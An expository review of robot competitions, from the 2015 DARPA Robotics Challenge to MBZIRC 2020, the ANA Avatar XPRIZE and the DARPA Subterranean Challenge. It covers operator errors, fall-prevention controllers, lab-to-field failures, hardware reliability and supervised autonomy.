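Operators on Team WPI-CMU, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, could steer the car well even when images arrived late, but they found it hard to control its speed by telling the robot to press the accelerator. The team therefore automated speed control and left the steering to a person. Its Atlas robot drove the course successfully on both days.

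### Mistakes by the best teams

Each of the top six teams made at least one major operator error, according to Atkeson and colleagues. They counted an error as major if it led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task.

On the second day, a Bonn operator triggered the wrong motion while Momaro was climbing out of the car. The team had to abandon the exit, and the robot restarted in front of the door. The day before, Momaro had got out faster than any other robot in the top five. The team partly blamed its own interface, which had no protection against dangerous commands. Later in the run, Momaro became entangled in debris, a situation the operators had never practised for. Trying to free it overheated several motors and used up the time the team needed for the stairs.

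IHMC and MIT, which both used Atlas robots, also made operator errors on the first day. IHMC's robot fell twice, partly because of a software bug. Boston Dynamics repaired the robot overnight. The operators avoided such errors on the second day, and the team finished second. MIT's robot broke a forearm in a fall, so the team had to skip the drill task, and the damage also affected its second day.

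Other failures happened because robots relied on operators who could suddenly lose contact with them. On the second day, CHIMP crashed the car after losing its link on the driving section, where DARPA had scheduled full communications. WPI-CMU's Atlas stood in front of the stairs for at least six minutes with no link while the clock ran. Atkeson and colleagues noted that CHIMP could easily have stopped by itself, and that they could have programmed their Atlas to carry on.

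Operators on all six teams made errors, but that does not mean their error rates were high. Suppose a crew gives 200 commands in a run and gets 1% of them seriously wrong. Over two one-hour runs, its chance of making at least one serious error would be 1 − 0.99^400, or about 98%. At an error rate of 0.5%, the chance would still be about 87%. So even a careful, well-trained crew would probably make a serious mistake, which is a good reason to build robots that can survive one.

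Atkeson and colleagues entered the contest believing that the robots were the problem and left it believing that "it is the human operators that are the real issue". They considered better human-robot interaction the most cost-effective way to improve performance, but they did not estimate what the alternatives would cost. Their own account also includes plenty of broken hardware, fragile behaviours and undetected bugs. The teams' reports support the weaker claim that operator error was common enough to spoil runs by even the best teams.

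### The dispute over speed

Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue team had designed CHIMP to stay upright without active balancing, but it fell, and its two runs went very differently. Carnegie Mellon's other team, WPI-CMU, used a two-legged Atlas that never fell and performed almost identically on both days. CHIMP's operators had aimed for a fast time, while WPI-CMU's cared only about points. One explanation was that CHIMP was less consistent only because it went faster.

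Atkeson and colleagues, who belonged to WPI-CMU, reviewed the videos and the teams' reports and found no evidence that any robot had fallen or made an error because it moved too fast. Hurrying had caused trouble for the operators instead. This finding did not favor their own team, since it meant that moving slowly was not what had kept their robot upright.

However, they judged from videos and voluntary reports, without measurements of speed and force for every fall. They also wrote that many of the wheeled and tracked robots had to take dynamics into account to avoid rolling over, which is hard to reconcile with dismissing speed entirely. The two statements need not conflict, because a robot can tip over slowly if it pulls on something or gets a track caught. But the finding is better read as a failure to find a case where speed did harm than as proof that speed was harmless.

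Going slowly can still help, because it gives people time to react. WPI-CMU's Atlas took a 40-centimetre step every four seconds, although it could walk reliably four times as fast. At the slower pace, it could pause at any point in its stride while the operators worked out what to do. On the first day, this let the operators stop the robot on the rough terrain when they saw one foot straddling two concrete blocks, and plan a way out.

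As a result, WPI-CMU finished its first run only about 30 seconds before the one-hour limit. The team scored 14 of a possible 16 points over the two days and came seventh, behind six teams that had all made major operator errors. DARPA ranked teams on their better run and used time to break ties, so a team could have one disastrous day and still place well. Someone choosing a robot for a contaminated building might well prefer WPI-CMU's to some of those that ranked higher.

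### Observers in the control rooms

Yanco, Norton and colleagues also studied eight teams as outside observers at the 2013 Trials, watching the robots on the field and the operators in the control rooms. They recorded critical incidents and what the operators said, and classified each team by its number of operators, its control methods and how much the operators interacted with the robot. They concluded that teams did better with fewer operators, more automation and more sensor fusion (combining data from several sensors in one display).

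Norton and colleagues did a similar but larger study at the Finals. They watched all 23 teams on the field and 20 of them in their control rooms. They split each task into subtasks and graded these by how complicated the movement or handling was. Better results were associated with a combination of features, including a good balance of work between operator and robot, and several fused displays that operators could view from different frames of reference, such as the robot's own position or a fixed point in the room.

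Both findings are plausible. WPI-CMU's division of the driving task illustrates the balance Norton and colleagues had in mind, and an operator who can see a gripper from only one angle will misjudge distances. But Bonn placed fourth with nine operators, which fits poorly with the advice to use fewer people.

With so few teams, patterns can also easily arise by chance. For eight teams, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so weaker but real effects will usually go undetected. For 20 teams, the threshold is about 0.44. If researchers tested 20 independent features that had no effect, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. The two studies are therefore more useful for suggesting features to test than for measuring how much each one helps.

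### Stopping a robot before it falls

WPI-CMU designed its controller on the assumption that something would go wrong. In *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, Atkeson and colleagues argued that their field had paid too much attention to robots being shoved and too little to robots pushing themselves over. A robot that presses too hard on a wall, for instance, pushes itself backwards. Their software estimated such forces, predicted whether they would topple the robot, and if so, froze it in time for a person to take over.

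The calculation treats the robot as a weight on top of a pole. Let *c* be the horizontal position of the robot's centre of mass, *v* its horizontal speed, *z* its height and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. The robot can come to rest only if its feet can press on the ground at a spot called the capture point, which lies at *c* + *v*√(*z*/*g*). The faster the robot drifts, the further away this spot is.

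A steady horizontal outside force *F* on a robot of mass *m* also shifts the spot, by *Fz*/(*mg*), and adding this shift gives the "corrected capture point". The robot had no skin that could detect a push, so the software compared the motion its model predicted with the motion the sensors measured and treated the difference as a push.

For example, if a 150-kilogram robot has its centre of mass one metre above the ground, a steady push of 75 newtons, roughly the weight of a full bucket of water, shifts the point by about 5 centimetres. A drift of 10 centimetres per second adds another 3. The feet can press only within the area they enclose, so if the corrected point moves outside that area and the push continues, the robot must take a step or fall. WPI-CMU set the alarm to go off earlier, at the edge of a smaller safe region inside that area.

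The team compared this signal with simpler ones. The centre of mass alone usually gave a warning too late because it doesn't account for speed. The ordinary capture point did not include outside forces. The centre of pressure, the point where the feet are pressing, was noisy and set off too many false alarms.

In the rehearsal for the Finals, the Atlas was stepping sideways through the door when the padded cage around its head caught on the frame. The software detected an unusual sideways force just before the robot was due to lift a foot, and stopped the walk with both feet on the ground. An operator then freed the robot. It went through the door four other times at the event without trouble.

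The drill incident on the second day was more dangerous. The robot's right forearm failed mechanically just as the robot began to cut. The arm moved out of control, wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. When the corrected capture point left the safe region, the software cancelled all planned arm movements and held the robot's pose while the balance controller kept running. The operator then brought the robot back upright by hand. As it recovered, the centre of pressure would have wrongly predicted another fall, but the corrected capture point moved steadily back towards the safe region. The team lost the point for the drill task, but the robot went on to the next task.

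Freezing works in such cases because the robot is causing the push, so stopping ends the push or at least keeps it from growing. If a person shoved the robot, it might need to step instead, and the software had no good way to tell the two situations apart. The team also switched off fall detection while the robot got out of the car, because contact with the seat and frame made it hard to determine a safe response. MIT disabled its automatic recovery steps during the exit for similar reasons.

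IHMC used a simpler version for tasks that involved the arms. The operator heard a beep when the capture point was about 2 centimetres off, and the beeping sped up as the error grew. At 4 centimetres, the arms stopped and the software cleared the planned movements. IHMC reported that operators no longer had to preview every motion and check repeatedly for collisions. Because they could rely on an emergency stop and the robot could survive a fall, they let it walk faster, and it fell less often.

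WPI-CMU credited its system with preventing two falls at the Finals. Nobody ran the same robot without it, so the claim depends on the model's prediction that the robot would have fallen. That prediction is easy to believe in the drill incident, where a loose arm was pushing the robot away from a wall. The evidence for such safeguards is probably stronger than the evidence for any particular screen layout, because the logs record step by step how the safeguards worked.

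### Operators with less than an hour of training

Atkeson and colleagues wanted interfaces with no typing and no checkboxes, ideally just a large green "go" button and an even larger red "stop" button. They noted that operators had made mistakes even after months of practice. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (Hauser, Watson and colleagues, 2024) describes a later $10 million contest for "avatars", robots that let a person see, feel and act somewhere else. Judges controlled the robots after just 45 to 60 minutes of training, and the builders could only watch.

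Seventeen teams competed in the final in Long Beach, California, in November 2022. A judge had 25 minutes to complete ten tasks in order, and failing any task ended the run. The tasks included speaking to a mission commander, picking out a heavy canister, undoing a bolt with a power drill and finding a rough rock by touch behind a curtain.

Four teams finished the course, in six of the 28 runs. Bonn won in 5 minutes and 50 seconds, while the fourth-placed team needed almost the full 25 minutes. Hauser and colleagues estimated that a person at the site could have done all the tasks in one or two minutes. The drill task stopped more runs than any other, and many operators dropped one of the two drills provided.

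Some accidents happened because newcomers behaved in ways the builders had not expected. One judge flexed their arms naturally while talking to the mission commander, and the robot copied the movement, snagged a cable and unplugged its own arm. Nobody could restart the arm remotely, so the run ended. An engineer who had practised for months might have learned to keep still without noticing the fault. Another robot crashed when its operator reversed over a rock. A rear camera might have prevented the crash, and Bonn's interface automatically showed a rear view whenever the robot backed up.

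Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues wrote in *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) that every team at the 2015 DARPA contest, including their own from Bonn, had needed highly trained operators. By 2022, a single judge could operate the Bonn team's robot after less than an hour of training. The judge moved a pair of mechanical arms that passed forces back from the robot, and the robot's head followed the judge's head movements.

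The interface should not get credit for the whole improvement, because the later contest was also easier. The floor was flat, 15 of the 17 robots ran on wheels, and the wireless network, though sometimes unreliable, carried live video. Teams had received sample objects five months earlier. The judges were not complete beginners, since the organisers had chosen those with the most experience from the semifinals.

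### Do better interfaces and practice reduce errors?

Hauser and colleagues looked for interface features associated with success. Teams whose controls pushed back on the operator's arms got better scores from judges and better task results. But these teams also got better ratings for their pictures and for how well judges could tell where sounds came from, which arm forces could not improve. Hauser and colleagues suspected that this force feedback was a marker of well-prepared teams.

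The number of tests is another reason for caution. The study made 200 comparisons between eight technical features and 25 outcomes, and accepted a 10% risk of a false positive in each. Chance alone would produce about 20 "significant" results, and the study reported 18. Eleven of these involved arm forces, which could reflect a real benefit or a single difference between strong and weak teams that affected all 11 results. The apparent advantage of having two arms is based on a comparison with only two one-armed teams.

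An experiment that changes one feature of the same robot is much more informative. Lenz and colleagues report a small test of Bonn's movable head. When the robot copied all of the operator's head movements, people completed the task in all seven attempts and took 71 seconds on average. When the head could only rotate, they again completed all seven but took 112 seconds. With a fixed view, they completed six of seven and took 158 seconds. The times varied so much that the difference between the first two versions could easily be chance, but the difference between full movement and a fixed view is less likely to be. Being able to look around an object saved time in that task. With only one failure in 21 attempts, the test cannot show whether it also prevented errors.

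The evidence on practice is mixed. The XPRIZE judges believed that training made a big difference, and that teams did better if they let judges practise with objects and tasks like those on the course. Yet in the judges' survey, the belief that most people would learn a system quickly had a correlation of only 0.17 with the task score, compared with 0.63 for how well judges could handle objects. Most systems scored well on ease of training, so there may have been too little variation to reveal an effect. Nobody kept systematic records of how each team used its hour.

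Bonn's experience in 2015 suggests that a familiar interface can sometimes make up for a lack of practice. Its driver had only a few trial runs before the Finals, all with the car's engine off, but used an ordinary gaming steering wheel and pedal that moved the robot's hand and leg directly. The driving went well on all three days, including the rehearsal. The team had also never practised getting out of debris, and that hurt its performance badly. Familiar controls probably help most with familiar tasks such as driving, and operators still need to rehearse recovering from trouble.

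Neither contest measured operator errors per command or per hour, so how much either remedy reduces them is unknown. Organisers could find out fairly easily by giving some operators an extra day of practice on the same robots and then counting their mistakes.

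## Why behaviours that worked in the laboratory failed at the contest

Many of the failures at Pomona had little to do with the operators. Teams had practised on copies of the course, some teams several times a day, but behaviours that worked at home failed because of small details. The robots also had undiscovered bugs, and their parts kept breaking.

### Small differences on the course

The drill bit that troubled KAIST was only slightly longer, but a robot that assumes the wrong length will misjudge where the tip is. Atkeson and colleagues list several similar cases. CHIMP, Carnegie Mellon's tracked robot, had problems when friction varied. AIST-NEDO's robot fell coming off the rough terrain because of a 4-centimetre error in ground height. A walking robot starts to shift its weight when it expects its foot to land, so an error of that size can leave it leaning on a foot that has not yet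 touched the ground.

WPI-CMU had to adjust several control settings that had been stable throughout its practice. The team suspected this was because its Atlas was running on a battery for the first time. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) explains that an electric motor's torque depends on the supply voltage, which drops under a sudden load and varies with the battery's temperature and age. A robot plugged into the mains largely avoids this. But most of Atlas's joints were hydraulic, so the effect would have been less direct, and nobody confirmed the cause.

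*Physical AI* (2026) sorts the differences between a simulator and the real world into four kinds, which also describe the differences between a replica course and the contest quite well. The robot or its surroundings may respond differently to a command, as with friction and battery power. The sensors may give different readings, as with the ground height. The robot may meet objects it never practised with, such as the longer drill bit. Finally, the builders may have counted something as a success that would fail in real use, such as a part pushed in to the right depth that would not hold. Each kind needs a different remedy, so engineers have to diagnose the problem before they change anything, which is hard to do during a one-hour run.

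Atkeson and colleagues had seen this before in Learning Locomotion, an earlier DARPA project in which research groups programmed a dog-like robot to cross difficult terrain. Behaviours that worked perfectly in their own laboratories often failed or became erratic on an "identical" set-up at a DARPA test site, and other teams had the same experience. Atkeson and colleagues give no success rates, so the size of the drop is unknown. Because the course was supposed to be the same, the failures suggest that the teams had unknowingly tuned their software to features of their own laboratories.

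### Bugs that practice did not expose

IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU, the three best teams using Atlas, all had bugs that caused falls or poor performance, even though they had tested extensively in simulation and on real robots in replicas of the course. IHMC had also been particularly careful with its software engineering, using automatic tests and nightly builds.

The best documented of these bugs was in the stair-climbing code of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). According to the team's final report, *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), the robot fell on the first step because the operators were short of time and rushing, the code had a bug, and the robot's body was swaying, probably because it had already fallen on the cinder blocks. Engineers found the bug in the log file and fixed it, and the robot climbed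 the stairs the next day. A practice run would rarely have combined a damaged robot with a rushed attempt at the stairs, so practice on the replica was unlikely to expose the problem.

Situations that the robots had not met in practice are a more likely explanation than bad luck for the visible bugs at all three teams. A rare bug can survive a lot of practice, but it is also unlikely to appear at the contest. Suppose a bug appears in one run out of 50. A team that makes three full practice runs a day for two weeks has a 43% chance of never seeing it, but the bug has only a 4% chance of appearing in two contest runs. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation unless the teams' code contained dozens of such bugs.

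The robots also kept changing. According to *A DRC post mortem by Teams ViGIR and HECTOR* (Kohlbrecher, Romay and colleagues, 2016), the first Atlas without a power cable dates to February 2015 and the version with electric forearms to April, two months before the Finals. Atkeson and colleagues called the new forearms a big factor in their software development and thought more time with the real robot on the replica would have helped.

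The rehearsal at Pomona could have revealed some of the differences between the replicas and the real course, but IHMC and WPI-CMU both skipped most of the tasks because their robots had no safety lines. WPI-CMU's engineers believed that a fall would fatally damage their robot. They later wrote that this lack of faith was a bad sign for putting humanoids to work soon.

Team ViGIR, a German-American group, also used an Atlas. On the first day, the robot drove flawlessly, but a mistake in configuring the software that carried messages over the degraded link disrupted behaviour control and footstep planning, so the operators switched to teleoperation, which was reliable but slow. The team scored three points, though Kohlbrecher and colleagues thought seven had been achievable. They acknowledged that they had done little testing with degraded communications, although DARPA had announced the restriction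 in advance.

### Would more simulation or formal proof have helped?

Atkeson and colleagues doubted that more tests in simulation would have made much difference. They had found errors even in models of simple robots with rigid parts. For instance, friction changed with dust, dirt and leaking hydraulic oil, joints had play in them, parts bent and aged, and computers introduced varying delays. A behaviour can succeed many times in a simulator that leaves these out and still fail on the real robot because of them.

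The simulators of the time also had more basic limitations. Kohlbrecher and colleagues found no openly available simulator in which an Atlas could both walk and handle objects. Before the 2013 Trials, IHMC tried the Gazebo simulator because it modelled collisions better than the team's own software. But with the robot's hands attached, the simulation was never stable enough for the team to practise any task that involved handling objects.

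Atkeson and colleagues had similar doubts about formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. The proof depends on assumptions about the robot and the world that usually leave out much of what can go wrong. Cornell researchers who worked with ViGIR were developing software of this kind, which would turn a task description into a plan guaranteed to meet the specification whatever the environment did. But the software relied on an abstract description of the robot that engineers wrote in advance. The guarantee would not cover a shutdown of the hydraulic pump, which happened to ViGIR's robot on the second day, unless the description included that possibility.

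These doubts are convincing for physical failures but less so for ordinary programming mistakes. ViGIR's communications fault did not depend on friction or contact, so a simulated robot on a degraded link might well have exposed it. Kohlbrecher and colleagues similarly recommended running simulations as part of routine software testing. The three teams' bugs are not described in enough detail to tell how many better tests could have caught.

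Engineers still rely on field testing, which *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024) calls the gold standard because faults appear there even after extensive simulation. Simulation can also lead engineers to spend time on faults that are unlikely to occur in reality. Atkeson and colleagues wondered whether robots could become reliable only through orders of magnitude more testing in varied real places, as cars do. They noted that this would be hugely expensive and that cars still have accidents and recalls. Waymo has since taken much the same approach with its driverless cars.

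### Broken arms and hot motors

WPI-CMU's Atlas broke down often, and the team had to rely on Boston Dynamics for repairs. The team often ran the robot with some parts broken, and its two electric forearms rarely worked at the same time. The team still planned to use both hands for the drill task. This method was more robust when both arms worked, but Atkeson and colleagues called the plan a big mistake and admitted to "wishful thinking" that the faults would go away before the contest.

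If each forearm worked half the time, independently of the other, a robot that needed both hands for a task would be ready 25% of the time, while a robot that could use either hand would be ready 75% of the time. WPI-CMU failed the drill task on both days, first because of what Atkeson and colleagues called a program design error and then because a forearm broke.

Heat was another common problem. The forearm motors on WPI-CMU's Atlas overheated and shut down automatically, and the team later concluded that it could have avoided this by planning for heat as well as movement. KAIST, which won the Finals, and Schaft, which won the Trials, had both put a lot of work into keeping their robots cool. ViGIR started late one day because of a broken arm, and its robot later fell while walking through the door after its pump shut down. The team suspected that the pump had overheated but never established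 the cause.

Hardware faults also limited what the teams tried. No robot used the handrail on the stairs, although people do so routinely. IHMC decided against it because its robot's wrist force sensors were faulty and its stiff arm joints made it hard to control how firmly the hand pressed. Teams did not always work around the faults they knew about. At the 2013 Trials, IHMC knew that its robot's right knee was prone to failure, but the operators forgot to make the robot stand up before it walked away from the valves, and the knee collapsed.

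### Failure records outside contests

Robots that work in the field also break down often. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) covers 44 examples of failures from 13 studies of ground robots used in search and rescue and military operations. The mean time between failures was 6 to 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. The control system and the parts that act on the surroundings were the most common sources of physical failures. Many robots, like the practised behaviours at Pomona, had been designed and tested for too narrow a range of conditions. In one study, 94% of failures stopped the robot's work until someone repaired it.

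*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) draws on ten studies covering 15 robot models. One study followed the regular use of 13 robots over two years, and another covered the search of the collapsed World Trade Center. Long records of routine use are especially valuable because they aren't limited to days chosen to show the robots at their best.

Wienke and Wrede (2017), in *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems*, asked robot developers how often their systems failed and received 61 complete replies. One group reported minutes to a few hours between failures, while another reported days to weeks. The survey could not explain this difference, but some systems may have been closer to finished products, or some respondents may have counted idle time. Hardware was the most frequent cause of failure. Wienke and Wrede had deliberately left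 out the environment as a cause, but eight respondents added it themselves. The results are only a rough guide because respondents answered from memory and most were at universities.

A more systematic record comes from Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle that surveys the deep sea. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz examined reports on 445 of its dives, up to 2024. On 43% of the dives, something didn't go to plan, but the crew had to abort only 5%. Sentry achieved its main scientific goals on the other 95%. Two language models classified the reports, and the researchers settled the cases where the models disagreed.

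| Record | Time between failures | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas, from Atkeson and colleagues | Hours or, at most, days | Hardware breakdown |
| Ground robots, from Carlson | 6 to 20 hours | Varies between studies |
| Research systems, from Wienke and Wrede | Minutes to hours, or days to weeks | Developer's judgement |
| Sentry, calculated from Thierauf and Scheutz | About 28 hours | Dive with any departure from the plan |
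| Sentry, calculated from Thierauf and Scheutz | About 225 hours | Aborted dive |

Sentry's two figures for time between failures differ by a factor of eight over the same 5,400 hours, so such a figure means little without a definition of failure. Sentry can stray from its path and still bring back useful data, whereas a two-legged robot that strays on a staircase will probably fall.

At Carlson's rates, a robot would get through a one-hour run without a failure 85% to 95% of the time. Most robots at Pomona did worse. Ordinary hardware failures therefore explain only part of the result, and the difficulty and unfamiliarity of the tasks probably explain much of the rest.

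### Firefighting at MBZIRC 2020

The University of Bonn's team had a similar experience five years later at the second MBZIRC in Abu Dhabi, where robots had to find and put out simulated fires in and around a building. This time the robots were supposed to work autonomously, so remote control cannot explain the failures. *Autonomous Fire Fighting with a UAV-UGV Team at MBZIRC 2020* (Quenzel, Splietker and colleagues, 2021) describes what went wrong with the team's drone and ground robot.

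The team had tested its drone in the laboratory and on an open field. At the contest, the drone had to start in a narrow space between the building and the operators' booth, which probably interfered with satellite positioning. In the final event, its software compared the satellite position with the known starting point and used the difference as a correction. The satellite position was drifting at that moment, so the correction was wrong by about 20 metres, and the drone crashed into the building.

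A laser scanner should have corrected the drone's position, but the team found after the event that this part of the software had been left switched off in every trial. On an earlier day, the drone had flown too high to see the fire. The team thought that its ultrasonic height sensor had probably measured the distance to the wall instead of the ground. On an open field, no wall would have been close enough to cause this error.

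Software problems kept the ground robot from competing on the first day. On the second day, its arm hit the target because the team had entered the fire's position incorrectly. As people steered the robot out of the building, a motor controller malfunctioned and it drove into a cupboard. The team had tested the controllers only with manual driving commands. Autonomous driving is more likely to cause "integrator wind-up", in which a controller keeps adding up past errors while the wheels cannot respond, then drives them far too hard. In the final event, the ground robot needed one reset, then found the fire, put it out by itself and earned full marks.

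Quenzel and colleagues blamed insufficient testing and last-minute changes. They repaired the drone, had it extinguish a heated mock-up, and concluded that the system now worked reliably. That conclusion is premature, because success on their own mock-up is the kind of evidence that had misled them before the contest. Their decision to simplify the ground robot's task is easier to defend. They had it look in two fixed places instead of searching generally, which left fewer things to test.

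### Were the videos misleading?

Atkeson and colleagues wrote that "there is something wrong with robotics" because their field produced convincing videos but performed poorly at the contest. They wanted much more emphasis on reliable systems, relative to simulations and theoretical results. They also blamed academic incentives, since universities do not reward the "last mile" of work needed to make software run dependably on a real robot.

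The charge is fair, but figures from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) suggest that the laboratory performance behind such videos may have been less reliable than it looked. IHMC reported that its robot succeeded at each task in more than four out of five attempts, both in the laboratory and in practice at the contest. At exactly four out of five, the robot would have only a 17% chance of completing all eight tasks without a failure. Over the two days of the Finals, it scored 15 points and had two falls that ended an attempt. That makes 15 successes in 17 attempts, or 88%, which is about the rate one would expect from the practice figures.

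IHMC's robot was probably no less reliable at the contest than in its laboratory, but at the contest it had to do eight tasks in a row while people watched every attempt. In its laboratory, a team could easily film one success at each task and edit the clips into a video of a very capable robot. ViGIR's low score and the Learning Locomotion results are better examples of laboratory behaviours failing elsewhere, because in those cases the robots did seem to perform worse outside their home laboratories.

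### Was the 2015 contest a failure?

Nearly a month after the contest, Popular Science called it a "bust". The magazine judged the event against DARPA's original 2012 plan, which included climbing a ladder and breaking through a concrete wall. It also objected that DARPA had first said fallen robots must get up by themselves, then let people lift them with a ten-minute penalty. CHIMP was the only robot that got up by itself. The writer proposed another contest with compulsory falls, so that teams would have to build sturdier machines.

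Weeks earlier, Robohub's *Don’t be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA’s Robotics Challenge* (2015), by the self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton, had responded to the videos of falls by arguing that the robots had improved a lot in 18 months. There were few spectacular falls at the 2013 Trials because tethers caught the robots. At the Finals, the robots had no tethers and needed much less remote control. A second Robohub article the next day pointed out that three of 16 teams had scored more than half the available points at the Trials, while ten of 23 had done so at the Finals, under harder conditions.

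That is a rise from 19% to 43%, but the two events are hard to compare. Each task at the Trials was worth up to four points, so teams could get partial credit. The tasks and many of the teams had also changed. The improvement was probably still real, because robots that had needed up to half an hour for a single task were now attempting eight in an hour.

Robohub was right that the robots had improved quickly, but Popular Science was closer to the truth about whether they were ready for use, and the competitors agreed with it. Atkeson and colleagues wrote that none of the robots, including their own, could have coped with a real disaster site such as Fukushima. They also expected dramatic improvements if DARPA held further contests of the same kind. DARPA never repeated the contest, so there was no equivalent of the 2005 desert race to test that prediction.

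### What learned walking has improved

Walking has improved the most since then. Engineers now commonly train a walking controller by trial and error in simulation, where graphics chips can run thousands of virtual robots at once. In a technique called domain randomisation, they give each virtual robot different friction, part weights and other properties, so the controller has to learn movements that work across the whole range. Aljalbout and colleagues credit large-scale simulation with very robust walking by four-legged robots on difficult terrain and, more recently, with progress in two-legged walking.

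Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real worlds, from the performance gap. For a controller π, the performance gap is |*J*<sub>sim</sub>(π) − *J*<sub>real</sub>(π)|, where *J* is the average total reward it earns in each world. A controller trained on enough variation can have a small performance gap even if the simulator is inaccurate, which partly answers the objection that simulators are never accurate enough. The performance gap needs to be read alongside the success rate, because a controller that fails equally often in both worlds has a gap of zero.

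Changes in friction and small errors in ground height should therefore trouble modern walking robots much less than they did the robots of 2015. Handling objects is harder because simulators simplify contact, so a grip that holds in simulation may slip in reality. A longer drill bit could still cause trouble. Simulators also rarely model batteries and usually leave out wear and temperature changes. Better training can help a robot cope with a weak motor, but it does not stop the motor from overheating or a forearm from breaking.

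Recovery from falls has improved too. At Pomona, no two-legged robot that fell got back up, which Atkeson and colleagues blamed on Atlas's heavy upper body and weak arms. Engineers can now train recoveries that teams in 2015 were afraid to practise, because a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage. Humanoids still fell at the Beijing games in 2025, but some got up without help.

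## Robots with and without an operator in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge

The robots at Pomona had crews of operators, and the Bonn team's crew had nine people. At DARPA's next big robotics contest, the Subterranean Challenge, one person had to supervise a team of robots that worked underground. Radio links there often failed, so the robots spent much of their time unsupervised. Members of a leading team later ran an experiment to measure how much the supervisor contributed.

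### Forty objects and one supervisor

The contest simulated a search for people after a mine collapse, an earthquake or a caving accident. DARPA held rounds in a research coal mine in August 2019 and at an unused nuclear power plant in February 2020, then cancelled the cave round because of the pandemic. Eight teams reached the September 2021 final, held in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, on a course with tunnel, urban and cave sections. Only robots could enter the course, and only a team's supervisor could command them or look at their data, according to *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022). The rest of the team could handle the robots only in a staging area at the entrance.

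Each team had one hour to find 40 objects, including backpacks, mobile phones, sources of carbon dioxide and mannequins that stood in for survivors. A team earned a point for each report that gave the right kind of object and a location within five metres of its true position. Each team could submit only 45 reports, which discouraged guessing.

CERBERUS, an international group of universities and companies, and CSIRO Data61, led by Australia's national science agency, each found 23 objects. CERBERUS won on a tie-break based on the time of the last find. Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023) list the other scores in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*. Their team, MARBLE, from the University of Colorado, came third with 18, and the other five teams found between 2 and 17.

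### Why supervisors gave up the joystick

At the nuclear plant, the team Coordinated Robotics drove a robot in until its video link began to fail, brought it back into range to act as a radio relay, and drove the next robot past it. This works, but most of the robots stand still because one person can drive only one at a time.

*Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes how CSIRO's team came to rely more on autonomous exploration over several events. At a practice event in 2019, the operators told the robots where to go point by point. By the coal mine round, the robots could explore by themselves, but the operators still preferred manual waypoints, which the team had tested for longer. At the nuclear plant, autonomous exploration accounted for most of the distance travelled and most of the objects detected.

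*Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes how the software worked by the final. The robots shared a map and marked its frontiers, where ground they could cross met unexplored space. They then bid for the frontiers. A task with reward *c* that a robot would finish after time *t* was worth *cλ<sup>t</sup>*, where *λ* is less than 1, so a robot that could get there quickly had an advantage. Robots that had lost contact with the base could still divide tasks among themselves.

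The engineers had tried giving higher rewards to frontiers that seemed to lead to larger spaces. The robots then neglected narrow tunnels and doorways, which were often the way into new areas, so the engineers gave every frontier the same reward. The supervisor could override the robots' choices by marking part of the map as a priority or assigning a task. This supervised autonomy left little need to steer the robots by joystick. In the final, the team's two Spots, four-legged robots made by Boston Dynamics, were under direct remote control for less than 2% of their working time, and its two tracked robots for 13% and 17%.

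The supervisor still had to check what the robots found. CSIRO's robots sent 203 reports during the final hour, and 174 of them were false alarms.

### Six missions with an operator and six without

Robinson et al., most of whom had worked on CSIRO's contest team, tested the same kind of system with and without an operator. Their paper covers 16 missions totalling ten hours, 12 of which make up the comparison. The other four were hour-long runs in natural caves, all with an operator, which the researchers analysed afterwards. The operators in these runs used direct remote control less than 4% of the time, which suggested that the robots might manage alone.

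The 12 comparison missions took place over three days at CSIRO's test site in Brisbane. In each 30-minute mission, usually three robots searched a course containing 16 objects. Two operators, each with about 100 hours of experience, took turns. An operator first ran a mission with full control, then watched the robots search the same course by themselves. Even in these "autonomous" missions, the operator directed the robots to a common starting point and, because the detectors raised so many false alarms, confirmed their detections. The comparison therefore tests whether robots need help exploring, not full autonomy.

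The table gives the number of objects that each mission found within the time limit, counted from the researchers' logs.

| Missions | Course | With operator | Without operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Total, out of 96 | | 90 | 79 |

Robinson et al. give the second total as 81, which seems to include two objects that the operator submitted after the 30-minute limit. By either count, the robots found more objects with an operator, and they also covered about 11% more ground.

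But seven of the 11 extra objects came from one pair of missions. The researchers had added an obstacle that narrowed a passage on the second course. In mission 6, a robot squeezed through but then stopped because its software generated no new task. The operator watching thought that a short push past a chair, or a couple of waypoints, would have been enough. In mission 8, robots on the same course did as well without an operator as with one, so the obstacle did not always stop them.

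The team with an operator did better in three pairs and drew in the other three. If operators made no difference, the same side would still win all three uneven pairs a quarter of the time. The operators clearly helped when the robots were stuck, but the experiment is too small to show that an operator would usually raise the score.

Operators also had less time to check reports when they were directing robots. They took an average of 103 seconds to look at a new detection, compared with 68 seconds when they were only watching, and another 101 seconds to submit it, compared with 31. Practice may explain some of this difference, because the operators always watched the autonomous mission second and had already seen that course. In missions 11 and 12, both teams found everything, but the robots without an operator finished about four minutes sooner.

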